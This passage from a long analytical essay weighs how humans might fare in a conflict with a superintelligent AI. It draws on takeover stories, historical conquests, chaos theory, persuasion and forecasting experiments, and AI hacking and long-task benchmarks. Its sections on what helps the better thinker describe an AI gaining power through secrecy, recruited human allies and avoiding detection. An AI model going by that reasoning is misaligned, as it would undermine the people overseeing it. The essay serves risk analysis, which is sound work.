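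But much of that memory is written down, and a machine can read it too. The unwritten part is easy to lose. When the United States wanted to make more Fogbank, a secret material used in its nuclear warheads, it found that it had kept few records of the process and that nearly all the experts had left.

The variety of human minds may be the more useful advantage. A thousand identical copies of KataGo, voting on every move, would presumably have lost the same ring of stones to Pelrine. But AI copies needn't stay identical. Genewein and colleagues consider the possibility of a society of very different AI specialists and generalists that organise themselves through something like a market, which could have much of the variety found among people.

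In other respects, copies of a machine could work together better than people do, because they could share what they learn directly. Arbital adds that a machine could use extra computing power to build one bigger mind, which might solve problems that a team cannot divide. It also assumes that the copies would cooperate perfectly. Copies that spent months on different work might come to disagree, but they would start with far fewer disagreements than eight billion people.

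People might not keep their lead in numbers either. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute keeps growing at its recent rate for ten years, each AI instance that can run today could multiply into more instances than there are people. They treat this as a hypothetical, and larger models might use up much of the growth. The copies would also need chips and electricity. An AI confined to one data centre might run only a few thousand copies of itself, and people who controlled the other data centres could keep it from running more.

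## How much does better thinking decide in war and politics?

If humans still controlled the power stations, factories and armies, they would begin a conflict with a superintelligence with an advantage in everything except thought. Some writers expect that advantage to vanish quickly, because a smarter opponent would find ways to get whatever it lacked. Others think war and politics are too unpredictable for intelligence to matter that much. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast and found that guests on opposite sides of the debate about human extinction mostly agree on the facts about the present, but disagree about forecasts and about what causes what.

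### Winning by thought alone

In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message* (online at Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky argued that a better mind needs very little to start with. The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star a second, with timing that makes sense only from Earth. People read the changes as ones and zeros. About four million arrive in a month and a half, and together they encode a picture. More pictures follow every ten years, and physicists use the second and third to work out how objects move in the world shown.

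Over the following millennia the humans conclude that their universe is a simulation, and that the beings who run it are slow and not very bright. The humans pretend to be stupid too, talk the aliens into giving them internet access and read the aliens' physics papers. Then they trick one alien into mixing some vials that came in the post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which let the humans act directly in the aliens' world. The takeover lasts three of the aliens' days, or half a billion years for the humans.

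Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein made very poor use of the evidence he had. He wrote that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He agreed with critics that a finite amount of data can support only so many conclusions, but said the limit is far higher than they imagine. One bit of data can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so twenty bits are in principle enough to pick one possibility out of a million.

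titotal, who is a computational physicist when not losing to Stockfish, replied that the data also have to be of the right kind. In a video of two falling apples, both speed up at the same rate and neither moves towards the other, which if anything counts against the idea that masses attract. The apples do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times as hard. A machine that had seen only the video could explain the fall equally well by supposing that the camera was in an accelerating spaceship. Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls and a delicate balance, shielded from draughts, to measure the attraction in 1798, and nobody makes such a measurement by accident. titotal illustrated the post with a picture of an apple and another of some grass, then admitted that both were computer-generated, so neither held any trace of general relativity to find.

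titotal is right about the apple, although Yudkowsky claimed only that the theory would be among those under consideration. The takeover in the story doesn't depend on the apple anyway. Its humans learn much of the aliens' physics from published papers, so they rely on experiments that the aliens have already done. Yudkowsky also gave them every other advantage. They think some 60 billion times as fast as the aliens, nobody suspects them, and they can prepare for eons before they act. The story is no evidence that a real machine would have any of this, but it does give a clear picture of what a takeover by thought alone would require.

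In *Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against expecting a superintelligence to have some weakness that balances its strengths. They compare people who expect this to dodos making a film about humans arriving on Mauritius, in which the hunters freeze in existential despair at the last minute and the dodos peck them to death. In reality, they write, the humans' advantages were simply advantages. They add that an army with machine guns usually beats an army without them, and that people remember the exceptions because they make better stories.

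KataGo's trouble with rings of stones shows that a much stronger player can have a fatal flaw, so the dodos' hope is slightly less silly than it sounds. The dodo is also an odd example of victory by intellect, because biologists mostly blame its extinction on the rats, pigs and monkeys that came with the ships, and the sailors didn't plan it. Machine guns are better evidence that an advantage in weapons wins battles, but an AI would first have to design such weapons and get somebody to build them.

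### Three conquests

In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described three cases from the early sixteenth century in which a small force beat a much larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and captured the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized its emperor at their first meeting and ruled through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, captured ports around the Indian Ocean from states that were far richer than Portugal and sometimes had more cannon than he did.

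Kokotajlo thought better weapons explained only part of this. He doubted that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. The invaders also planned well, and they were good at judging which promises they could break and which groups they could turn against each other. He attributed this skill to experience, because the Spanish and Portuguese had been seizing islands and ports for generations, while their opponents had never met such an enemy. He concluded that an AI would need only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning to take over much of the world. It might begin as an adviser to one human faction and end up ruling through the people who obeyed it.

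The obvious objection is that disease explains much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after the Aztecs had driven Cortés out of their capital, and killed the emperor who had led them. An epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons then fought a civil war for the throne. In a comment on the AI Impacts post, Matthew Barnett cited the historian Alfred Crosby and the writers Charles Mann and Jared Diamond for the view that disease mattered more than weapons or strategy. He pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long histories. His best reply to the disease objection is the case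 of Afonso, who did not benefit from an epidemic.

The conquering forces look much larger once local allies are counted. At the final siege of the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native warriors. His main allies, the Tlaxcalans, had long been at war with the Aztecs and had good reason to use him. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), explains the outcome mainly by disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons. He treats the exceptional genius of the conquistadors as a myth, since kidnapping rulers and recruiting their enemies were already standard Spanish practice.

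Much of the evidence for Cortés's genius comes from the winners. In *The Aztec Empire*, Gardiner notes that Spanish accounts recast the conquest as a just war and belittled the native population. Cortés had launched the expedition illegally, so he had a particular reason to make his decisions look brilliant in his letters to the king.

Kokotajlo also wrote, incorrectly, that the conquistadors had few failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés defeated in 1520, landed in Florida eight years later with about 300 men, four of whom survived. The Spanish didn't conquer the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513. He also wanted ports that ships could support, rather than the interiors of empires.

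The three cases are still evidence against the assumption that a small force can't threaten a large society. They are weaker evidence about intellect, because Cortés was no cleverer than the people he conquered. He had weapons they lacked, experience of this kind of war, and the support of neighbouring peoples who hated his enemy. An AI could read every history of conquest ever written, but we don't know whether that would be as useful as Cortés's fifteen years in the Caribbean. As Kokotajlo says, no AI would have practised taking over the world.

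### How quickly predictions run out

The opposing argument is that better thinking brings diminishing returns in a world nobody can predict. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that could calculate the whole future because it knew the position of every particle and every force in nature. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, answer him with chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so any error in the starting measurements eventually makes the forecast useless.

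Suppose a forecaster knows a storm's position to within e kilometres, and this error doubles every day. After n days the error is e · 2ⁿ. If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches L kilometres, it lasts for

n = log₂(L / e) days

With a starting error of 1 kilometre and a limit of 1,000 kilometres, the forecast lasts about ten days. Measuring to the nearest metre adds only about ten more days, because the error doubles daily. Measuring to the nearest millimetre adds another ten. A fifty-day forecast would require a starting position accurate to a nanometre, the width of a few atoms. The real atmosphere is even harder to predict, because the smallest errors grow fastest. Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages.

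No amount of thought can overcome this, because quantum physics prevents anyone from measuring the starting point exactly. A superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed, just as climate scientists can describe a typical January without forecasting any particular day. But some chaotic systems also change their typical behaviour unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes important parts of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a machine to control a particular person precisely over a long period.

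Prediction and control are different skills, though. A casino can't predict a single spin of the roulette wheel, but it can set the odds so that it profits anyway. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* similarly argues that a good planner would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Chaos can even help someone who can keep correcting course. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers were able to send an old spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel because small pushes at the right moments have large effects on an orbit under the combined pull of the Earth and the Moon. A machine that adjusted its plans every hour based on how people reacted would not need to know what they would do next year.

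### Facts that nobody has

Another limit comes from missing information. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) discuss problems that a larger sample can't solve. They note that recent American election polls often get replies from fewer than 2 per cent of the people they contact. Suppose 2 per cent reply, and 52 per cent of those favour one candidate. Without assumptions about the people who didn't reply, the candidate's true support could be anywhere from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. Contacting ten times as many people wouldn't narrow that range if 98 per cent still didn't reply.

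Pollsters get a useful answer by assuming that the people who don't reply resemble the people who do. Under what Charles Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions that deserve less belief. Comparing decisions raises the same problem, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the option they rejected. A government that answers a threat with sanctions never learns how the other side would have responded to an offer of talks.

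Decision theory can rule out any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Several options usually remain, and which is best depends on facts the decision-maker doesn't have. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that the machine-learning methods behind current AI will handle such problems better than people do.

They limit this doubt to current methods, and the difficulty they describe applies to people at least as much. They say a different kind of data would solve it, such as tax records for people who won't report their income to a survey. In a conflict, the corresponding data would be the other side's messages, bank accounts and camera footage. A machine with access to these could observe what its opponents were doing instead of deducing it. People who kept it out of their networks would deny it that information, however clever it was.

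### Are leaders the cleverest people?

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman apply the argument about prediction to strategy. They distinguish work that others can check when it is finished, such as a bridge design, from strategies that take years to prove right or wrong. They expect AI to excel at checkable work but to have little advantage in long-term strategy, because elaborate plans with many branches are useless once the situation becomes unpredictable. If they are right, AI would be worth much more as an engineer than as a chief executive.

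Their evidence includes cognitive tests that Swedish men took for military service. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 above, and members of parliament scored 0.7 above. They argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average.

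The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. Chief executives of larger firms typically scored higher, from 0.4 above average at the smallest firms in the data to 0.6 at medium-sized firms and 0.85 at the largest. Boards and voters also choose leaders for their contacts, confidence and charm, and the winner of an election needn't be the person who would govern best. The scores cover only the small range of ability found among Swedish conscripts, so they can't show what a mind far outside that range would achieve.

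A better argument is that a machine would have difficulty learning long-term strategy. A program can return to the same position in a game many times and try different moves, but nobody can rerun a war. Barak and Edelman add that training gives less and less guidance as the sequence of decisions gets longer. If each decision has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through fifty decisions, and the program learns little from the rest. People face the same difficulty, because they have fought few world wars to learn from.

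One reader objected that the essay would have to rule out every long-term strategy that people can't match, since an AI needs to find only one. The essay also compares a long-term AI with people who have their own AI engineers and advisers, so its optimism doesn't extend to people working unaided.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for focusing on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. Like Chollet, they attribute most of what modern people can do to tools and knowledge, not better brains. In their view, a capable machine becomes dangerous only if it gains power, so they want to prevent that with access limits, monitoring and automatic shutoff switches.

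Narayanan and Kapoor also think people are already close to the best possible performance at some tasks. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, says these predictions are already false or soon will be. Narayanan and Kapoor's caution about persuasion is reasonable. In an experiment they describe, an AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. Many people would do that unprompted, so it is a much easier task than talking a guard into opening a door.

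Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between intelligence and power is useful, but people have often used intelligence to gain power. Cortés turned 500 men into a great army largely by persuading the Aztecs' enemies to join him. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their case is weakest for the kind of conflict where unaided people would be in the most trouble.

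### Twenty steps

A small advantage at each step can matter a great deal in a long plan. Suppose a plan has twenty steps that must all succeed, and the outcome of one doesn't affect the others. A planner who gets each step right 95 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of completing the plan (0.95²⁰). A planner who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰), more than twice as high.

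This assumes that the first mistake ends the plan. Real planners usually try again, and the chances then look very different.

| What happens after a failure | Success at 95% per step | Success at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| The plan ends | 36% | 82% |
| The planner can retry each step once | 95% | 99.8% |
| The planner can keep retrying, but one failure in five ends the plan | 81% | 96% |

With one retry per step, the gap between the two planners falls from 46 percentage points to about five. Retrying helps the weaker planner more because it has more mistakes to correct. People would therefore do best in a conflict where mistakes do little damage and there is time to recover from them.

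Resources let a side try again after a plan fails. In the winter of 1862–63, the Union general Ulysses Grant tried several routes to the Confederate fortress of Vicksburg, and every one failed. He had the men and supplies to keep trying, found a way past the fortress in the spring and took it in July. The German officers who tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944 didn't have the resources for another attempt. When he survived the bomb, their coup collapsed within hours.

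Speed matters too. If a military staff needs a day to make a new plan, a mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast needs about a minute and a half. This advantage is large in a cyberattack but small in building a factory. The faster side can also respond to its opponent's new plan before the opponent has finished writing it.

A better thinker may also find a plan with fewer steps. If each step is 95 per cent reliable, a five-step plan succeeds 77 per cent of the time without retries. Raising the reliability of each step in the original twenty-step plan to 98 per cent would help less, giving a success rate of 67 per cent.

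### When the weaker side wins a war

The weaker side in a war has some hope of winning. The political scientist Ivan Arreguin-Toft studied nearly 200 wars between unequal opponents since 1800. According to Nieman Watchdog, a website for journalists, the stronger sides had on average ten times the power of their opponents, but the weaker sides won nearly 29 per cent of the wars. The French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture* (2013), a reading note on his book, gives the results by period.

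| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguin-Toft attributes the results to how the two sides' strategies interact. When both fight the same way, the stronger side tends to win because it can make full use of its greater numbers. When they fight in opposite ways, as when guerrillas avoid battle with a conventional army, the weaker side tends to win. In the 2001 article that preceded the book, he reported that weaker sides won more than 60 per cent of wars in which the two sides used opposite strategies.

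Judging who won can be hard. The publisher's summary of the book says the theory explains how the United States won in Afghanistan in 2002 within a few months, but the Taliban retook the country in 2021.

"Weak" here means having fewer soldiers and a smaller population. The guerrillas could think as well as the generals they fought, and usually knew the country better. The figures therefore show that a side with far fewer resources can win by choosing how to fight, not that a less intelligent side can beat a more intelligent one. People fear that an AI would win in roughly this way, since it might have far fewer resources than humanity at the start of a conflict.

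If the machine gained the upper hand, people might later become the guerrillas, but the reasons guerrillas win would give them only limited comfort. Andrew Mack argued in "Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars" (1975) that a great power often loses because it has less at stake. Its survival isn't in danger, its voters tire of the war, and it eventually withdraws. The United States left Vietnam in 1973 with its army undefeated. A machine would have no voters, and it might have nowhere else to go. Occupying armies also usually want people to work and pay taxes, which limits how many they are willing to kill. A machine that had no use for people would lack that restraint.

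### What helps the better thinker

Secrecy probably helps the better thinker most. If nobody notices a plan, the planner can fail and try again many times without the opponent responding. In "That Alien Message", the humans win because the aliens never learn that they are in a contest. A machine that had to show its intentions early would face opponents who could cut off its power or refuse to deal with it.

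Knowing the other side's secrets helps too, but only if one has the means to use them. The historian John Keegan compared two battles of the Second World War in *Intelligence in War* (2003). Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, American codebreakers learned where the Japanese navy would strike. The Americans ambushed it with three aircraft carriers and sank all four carriers it had brought. On Crete a year earlier, the British commander had read detailed German plans for an airborne invasion, but his troops lacked aircraft, radios and heavy weapons, and they lost the island in under two weeks.

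Time to prepare favours whichever side thinks faster, as long as preparation is mostly thinking. A machine that went unnoticed for a year could use the time to work out the likely responses to its plans and what to do if a step failed. Warning helps people because it gives them time to prepare too. They could decide in advance who has the authority to shut down a data centre and practise doing it, instead of having to plan under pressure against a faster opponent.

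People's greatest initial advantage would be their control of resources, which also reduces the value of a better plan. A side with ample resources can survive mistakes, as Grant did, and can win without predicting much. But people would keep this advantage only while they acted together. Cortés got most of his army from people who thought he was useful to them, and a machine could seek allies in the same way by offering money, technical help or weapons designs. As long as people refused such offers and kept control of electricity, chips and weapons, the machine would have to ask for whatever it needed, and every request would give them another chance to discover its plans.

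## Where do people stand against AI in open contests today?

A machine that had to ask people for what it needed would depend on its ability to persuade them. Researchers have tested AI persuasion against trained human opponents, and have compared people and AI at forecasting, strategy and other skills that matter more in a real conflict than chess does. None of the systems they tested is a superintelligence, but some of the results show why the machine won, which is better evidence about a stronger machine than the score is.

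### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI model. As a baseline, other participants chatted with an AI about something neutral.

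The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. Another 19 persuaders were professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

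| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The best person's estimated effect was 9.9 points, below the AI models' average of 13.9 in the same experiments.

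Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. A debater's typical reply had 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Under the limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how much opinions shifted. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

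In the remaining experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. They increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the AI increased it by 21 pence.

These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation.

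The human persuaders had almost no help during the conversations. They couldn't paste in text or type while waiting for a reply, which slowed them down further. They were strangers to the participants, and experienced politicians or negotiators might have done better. Giving away part of £1 is also a small favour, like the £20 donation in the experiment that Narayanan and Kapoor described.

The AI's advantage looks more like Bostrom's speed superintelligence than his quality superintelligence. A far stronger system would presumably keep that advantage. It might also find better arguments, but we can't learn from these experiments whether it would. People dealing with such a system could limit how much it writes and take their time answering. That removed the whole gap here, although a machine with better arguments might not need the extra words.

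### Negotiation, war games and a dogfight

The board game Diplomacy tests how well a player can manage several rivals at once, which is harder than persuading one person for fifteen minutes. Seven players control the powers of Europe before the First World War, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. The game has no dice, and players are free to break their promises.

In 2022 Meta entered a program called Cicero in an online Diplomacy league without telling the other players that it was a machine. It played 40 games against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, about twice its opponents' 12.4 per cent, and it ranked in the top tenth of players with more than one game. Turns lasted only about five minutes, and the league's members were keen players, not a selection of the world's best.

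Cicero seems to have won mainly through its moves. In "More Victories, Less Cooperation" (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen further games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed them, but it was poor at deceiving and persuading. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so its weakness in conversation is weak evidence about today's systems. Its secrecy matters more, because six people who know that the seventh player is a dangerous machine can join forces against it, and Cicero's opponents had no reason to.

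Stratego is a war board game in which players can't see what their opponent's pieces are. In 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported that their program Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, one of the most successful Stratego players ever. Training the program cost only a few thousand dollars. Hidden information therefore doesn't protect people from losing to a program in a game with fixed rules, which the program can practise millions of times.

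Programs have also beaten people in simulated combat. In August 2020 the American military research agency DARPA held five dogfights in a flight simulator between an experienced F-16 pilot and a program from the company Heron Systems. The program won all five. It received the exact position of both aircraft at every moment, while the pilot had to look for his opponent through a virtual-reality headset. Real sensors are much less reliable, so the program won partly because the fights were simulated.

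War games about whole crises are harder to score, though a military crisis is where people would most need to know how they compare with AI. Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and gave language models the same scenario (*Human vs. Machine*, 2024). The models' choices resembled the experts' overall but differed in many details. The experts didn't play against the models, so there was no winner, and the study doesn't show who would have planned better.

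### Forecasting

Forecasting is easier to score, because every question eventually has an answer. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal Cup in which hundreds of entrants estimate the chances of events over about four months. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

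Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winning system. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the best available, and serious forecasters often use AI for research, so the Cup is weak evidence about unaided people. If some of the people who lost had AI help, though, unaided people would probably have done no better.

Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison. It chooses ten professionals with excellent records, known as Pros, and combines their forecasts into one. It does the same with the ten best bots. If the Pros give probability p to what actually happens and the bots give it b, the bots' score on that question is

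100 · ln(b / p)

A negative score means the Pros did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03. At that average, if the Pros gave an event a 60 per cent probability and it happened, the bots would typically have given it about 49 per cent. In summer 2026 the bots averaged −0.26, which is equivalent to giving the same event 59.8 per cent. Wilson (2026) notes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

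In the summer, four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, but Pros took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Adding more bots to the team lowered its score, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The rules somewhat favored the Pros. *FutureEval Spring Results*, which describes the contest held earlier in 2026, reports that they had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' answers. The Pros worked more as a group than as ten individuals, and they still only matched the bots.

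Superforecasters, whose tournament records put them among the world's best forecasters, may also have lost their lead over AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems had probably caught up with them on a continually updated set of questions. One system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets.

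Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disagrees. In *Not So Fast*, it reports that language models haven't equalled its forecasters in work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also describes a case in which superforecasters were right to barely change their estimate when the news seemed dramatic but the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had given no signal. It argues that a program that follows market prices will change its forecast whenever the market overreacts. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the weakness it describes is plausible.

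De Neufville has changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, he thought they were close. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he isn't a neutral judge either.

Equal scores have two possible explanations. People and AI may be about equally good for now, in which case a much stronger system would pull ahead. Or both may be near the limit that luck and missing information set on any forecast, in which case even a superintelligence would gain little on questions like these. We can't tell which from the scores, because they compare forecasters only with each other. Prediction markets offer a hint that the limit isn't that close. Hindustan Times reports that one developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94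 million in seven months of betting, so market prices may still leave much room for better forecasts. But he is one of the most successful bettors among a great many, and some of his success must be luck.

All these contests cover events a few months away, so they provide little evidence about plans that take years. No comparable test of people exists for such plans.

### Hacking

Of these tests, computer attacks are the closest to a real conflict, although the published figures come from exercises without an opponent. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on it. The exercise begins with the attacker already inside the network.

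In tests that AISI reported in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In an earlier round, Mythos Preview had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

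With only ten attempts, six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent, so the difference between the two models could be luck. That difference is less important than the fact that either model can finish at all.

The 20 hours are an estimate of how long the work takes, and no human team raced the models. More importantly, AISI says that its simulations have no active defenders or defensive software, and that attackers aren't penalized for setting off alerts. A model that succeeds in these simulations might still get caught on a defended network.

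It would be hard to repeat the exercise with unaided defenders. People unaided in the loose sense could monitor the network with ordinary security software. People unaided in the strict sense couldn't see the attack, and their only defence would be to unplug the machines. Unplugging works however clever the attacker is, if people notice in time and can manage without the network. A far stronger system would probably complete the attack more often and faster, but these tests give no way to estimate how well it would hide.

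### Learning unfamiliar rules

People might hope to do better against a machine when the situation is new to both sides. KataGo kept losing to the same trick because it couldn't learn during the contest. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests this kind of learning with small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning.

Before the March 2026 launch, the ARC Prize Foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public who weren't selected for puzzle skill. People could solve every game. They had no computer tools or notepad, so they were unaided in the strict sense, apart from the screen they played on.

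In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long.

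Memory affected Astra's score far more than its reasoning setting did. With OpenAI's features on and the reasoning setting off, Astra still scored 96.7 per cent. That is 34 points above its best result on the standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Many reports had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's figure came from the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that keeping the reasoning and condensing the record tripled the company's scores.

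The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because it treats them all alike. The higher figure seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human players could remember their thinking from one turn to the next.

Astra also learned from less experience than people did. With OpenAI's features, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. That median includes only people who finished the level. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer moves than machines even after machines could solve the games.

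An unfamiliar trick might therefore give people less time than it would have a few years ago, because a stronger machine might not need hundreds of failures to understand it. But the games have fixed rules, small boards and no opponent who changes plans, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. Exceptional puzzle-solvers might also have needed far fewer moves than the median member of the public.

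### Long tasks

A conflict would last much longer than a puzzle, so it matters how long a machine can work without going wrong. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, measures this with a "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of the tasks are in software, and the people METR timed had relevant expertise. They worked on computers, so they were unaided in the loose sense at best.

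To calculate the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is ten hours and β is 1. The model then has an 80 per cent chance on a task that takes a person two and a half hours, and a 20 per cent chance on one that takes 40. A ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours, or that it can be trusted with every ten-hour job.

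Estimating h requires tasks that the model often fails. When a model completes nearly every task in the collection, its horizon lies beyond the longest tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate a lot. In May 2026 METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable for this reason. Adding longer tasks is expensive because someone has to estimate how long each would take a person, and the direct way to find out is to pay an expert for weeks of work.

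METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes the claim that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Progress on tasks that a computer can check remained exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models were weaker where success depends on judgement. METR had the models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

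Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one quite easily, but the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder.

Naam argues more broadly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. He also argues that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had projected. Ordinary work is messier than a test with a clear pass mark. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which hadn't published comparable detail, so his argument may not hold for every leading company.

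These results fit Barak and Edelman's expectation that AI will do best at work that others can check. Planning a conflict depends heavily on judgement, and people still seem to have an advantage over the systems of late 2026 there. That advantage may not last. In forecasting, which also takes judgement, the Pros went from a clear lead over the bots to a virtual tie in about a year.

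## What changes when people may use machines?

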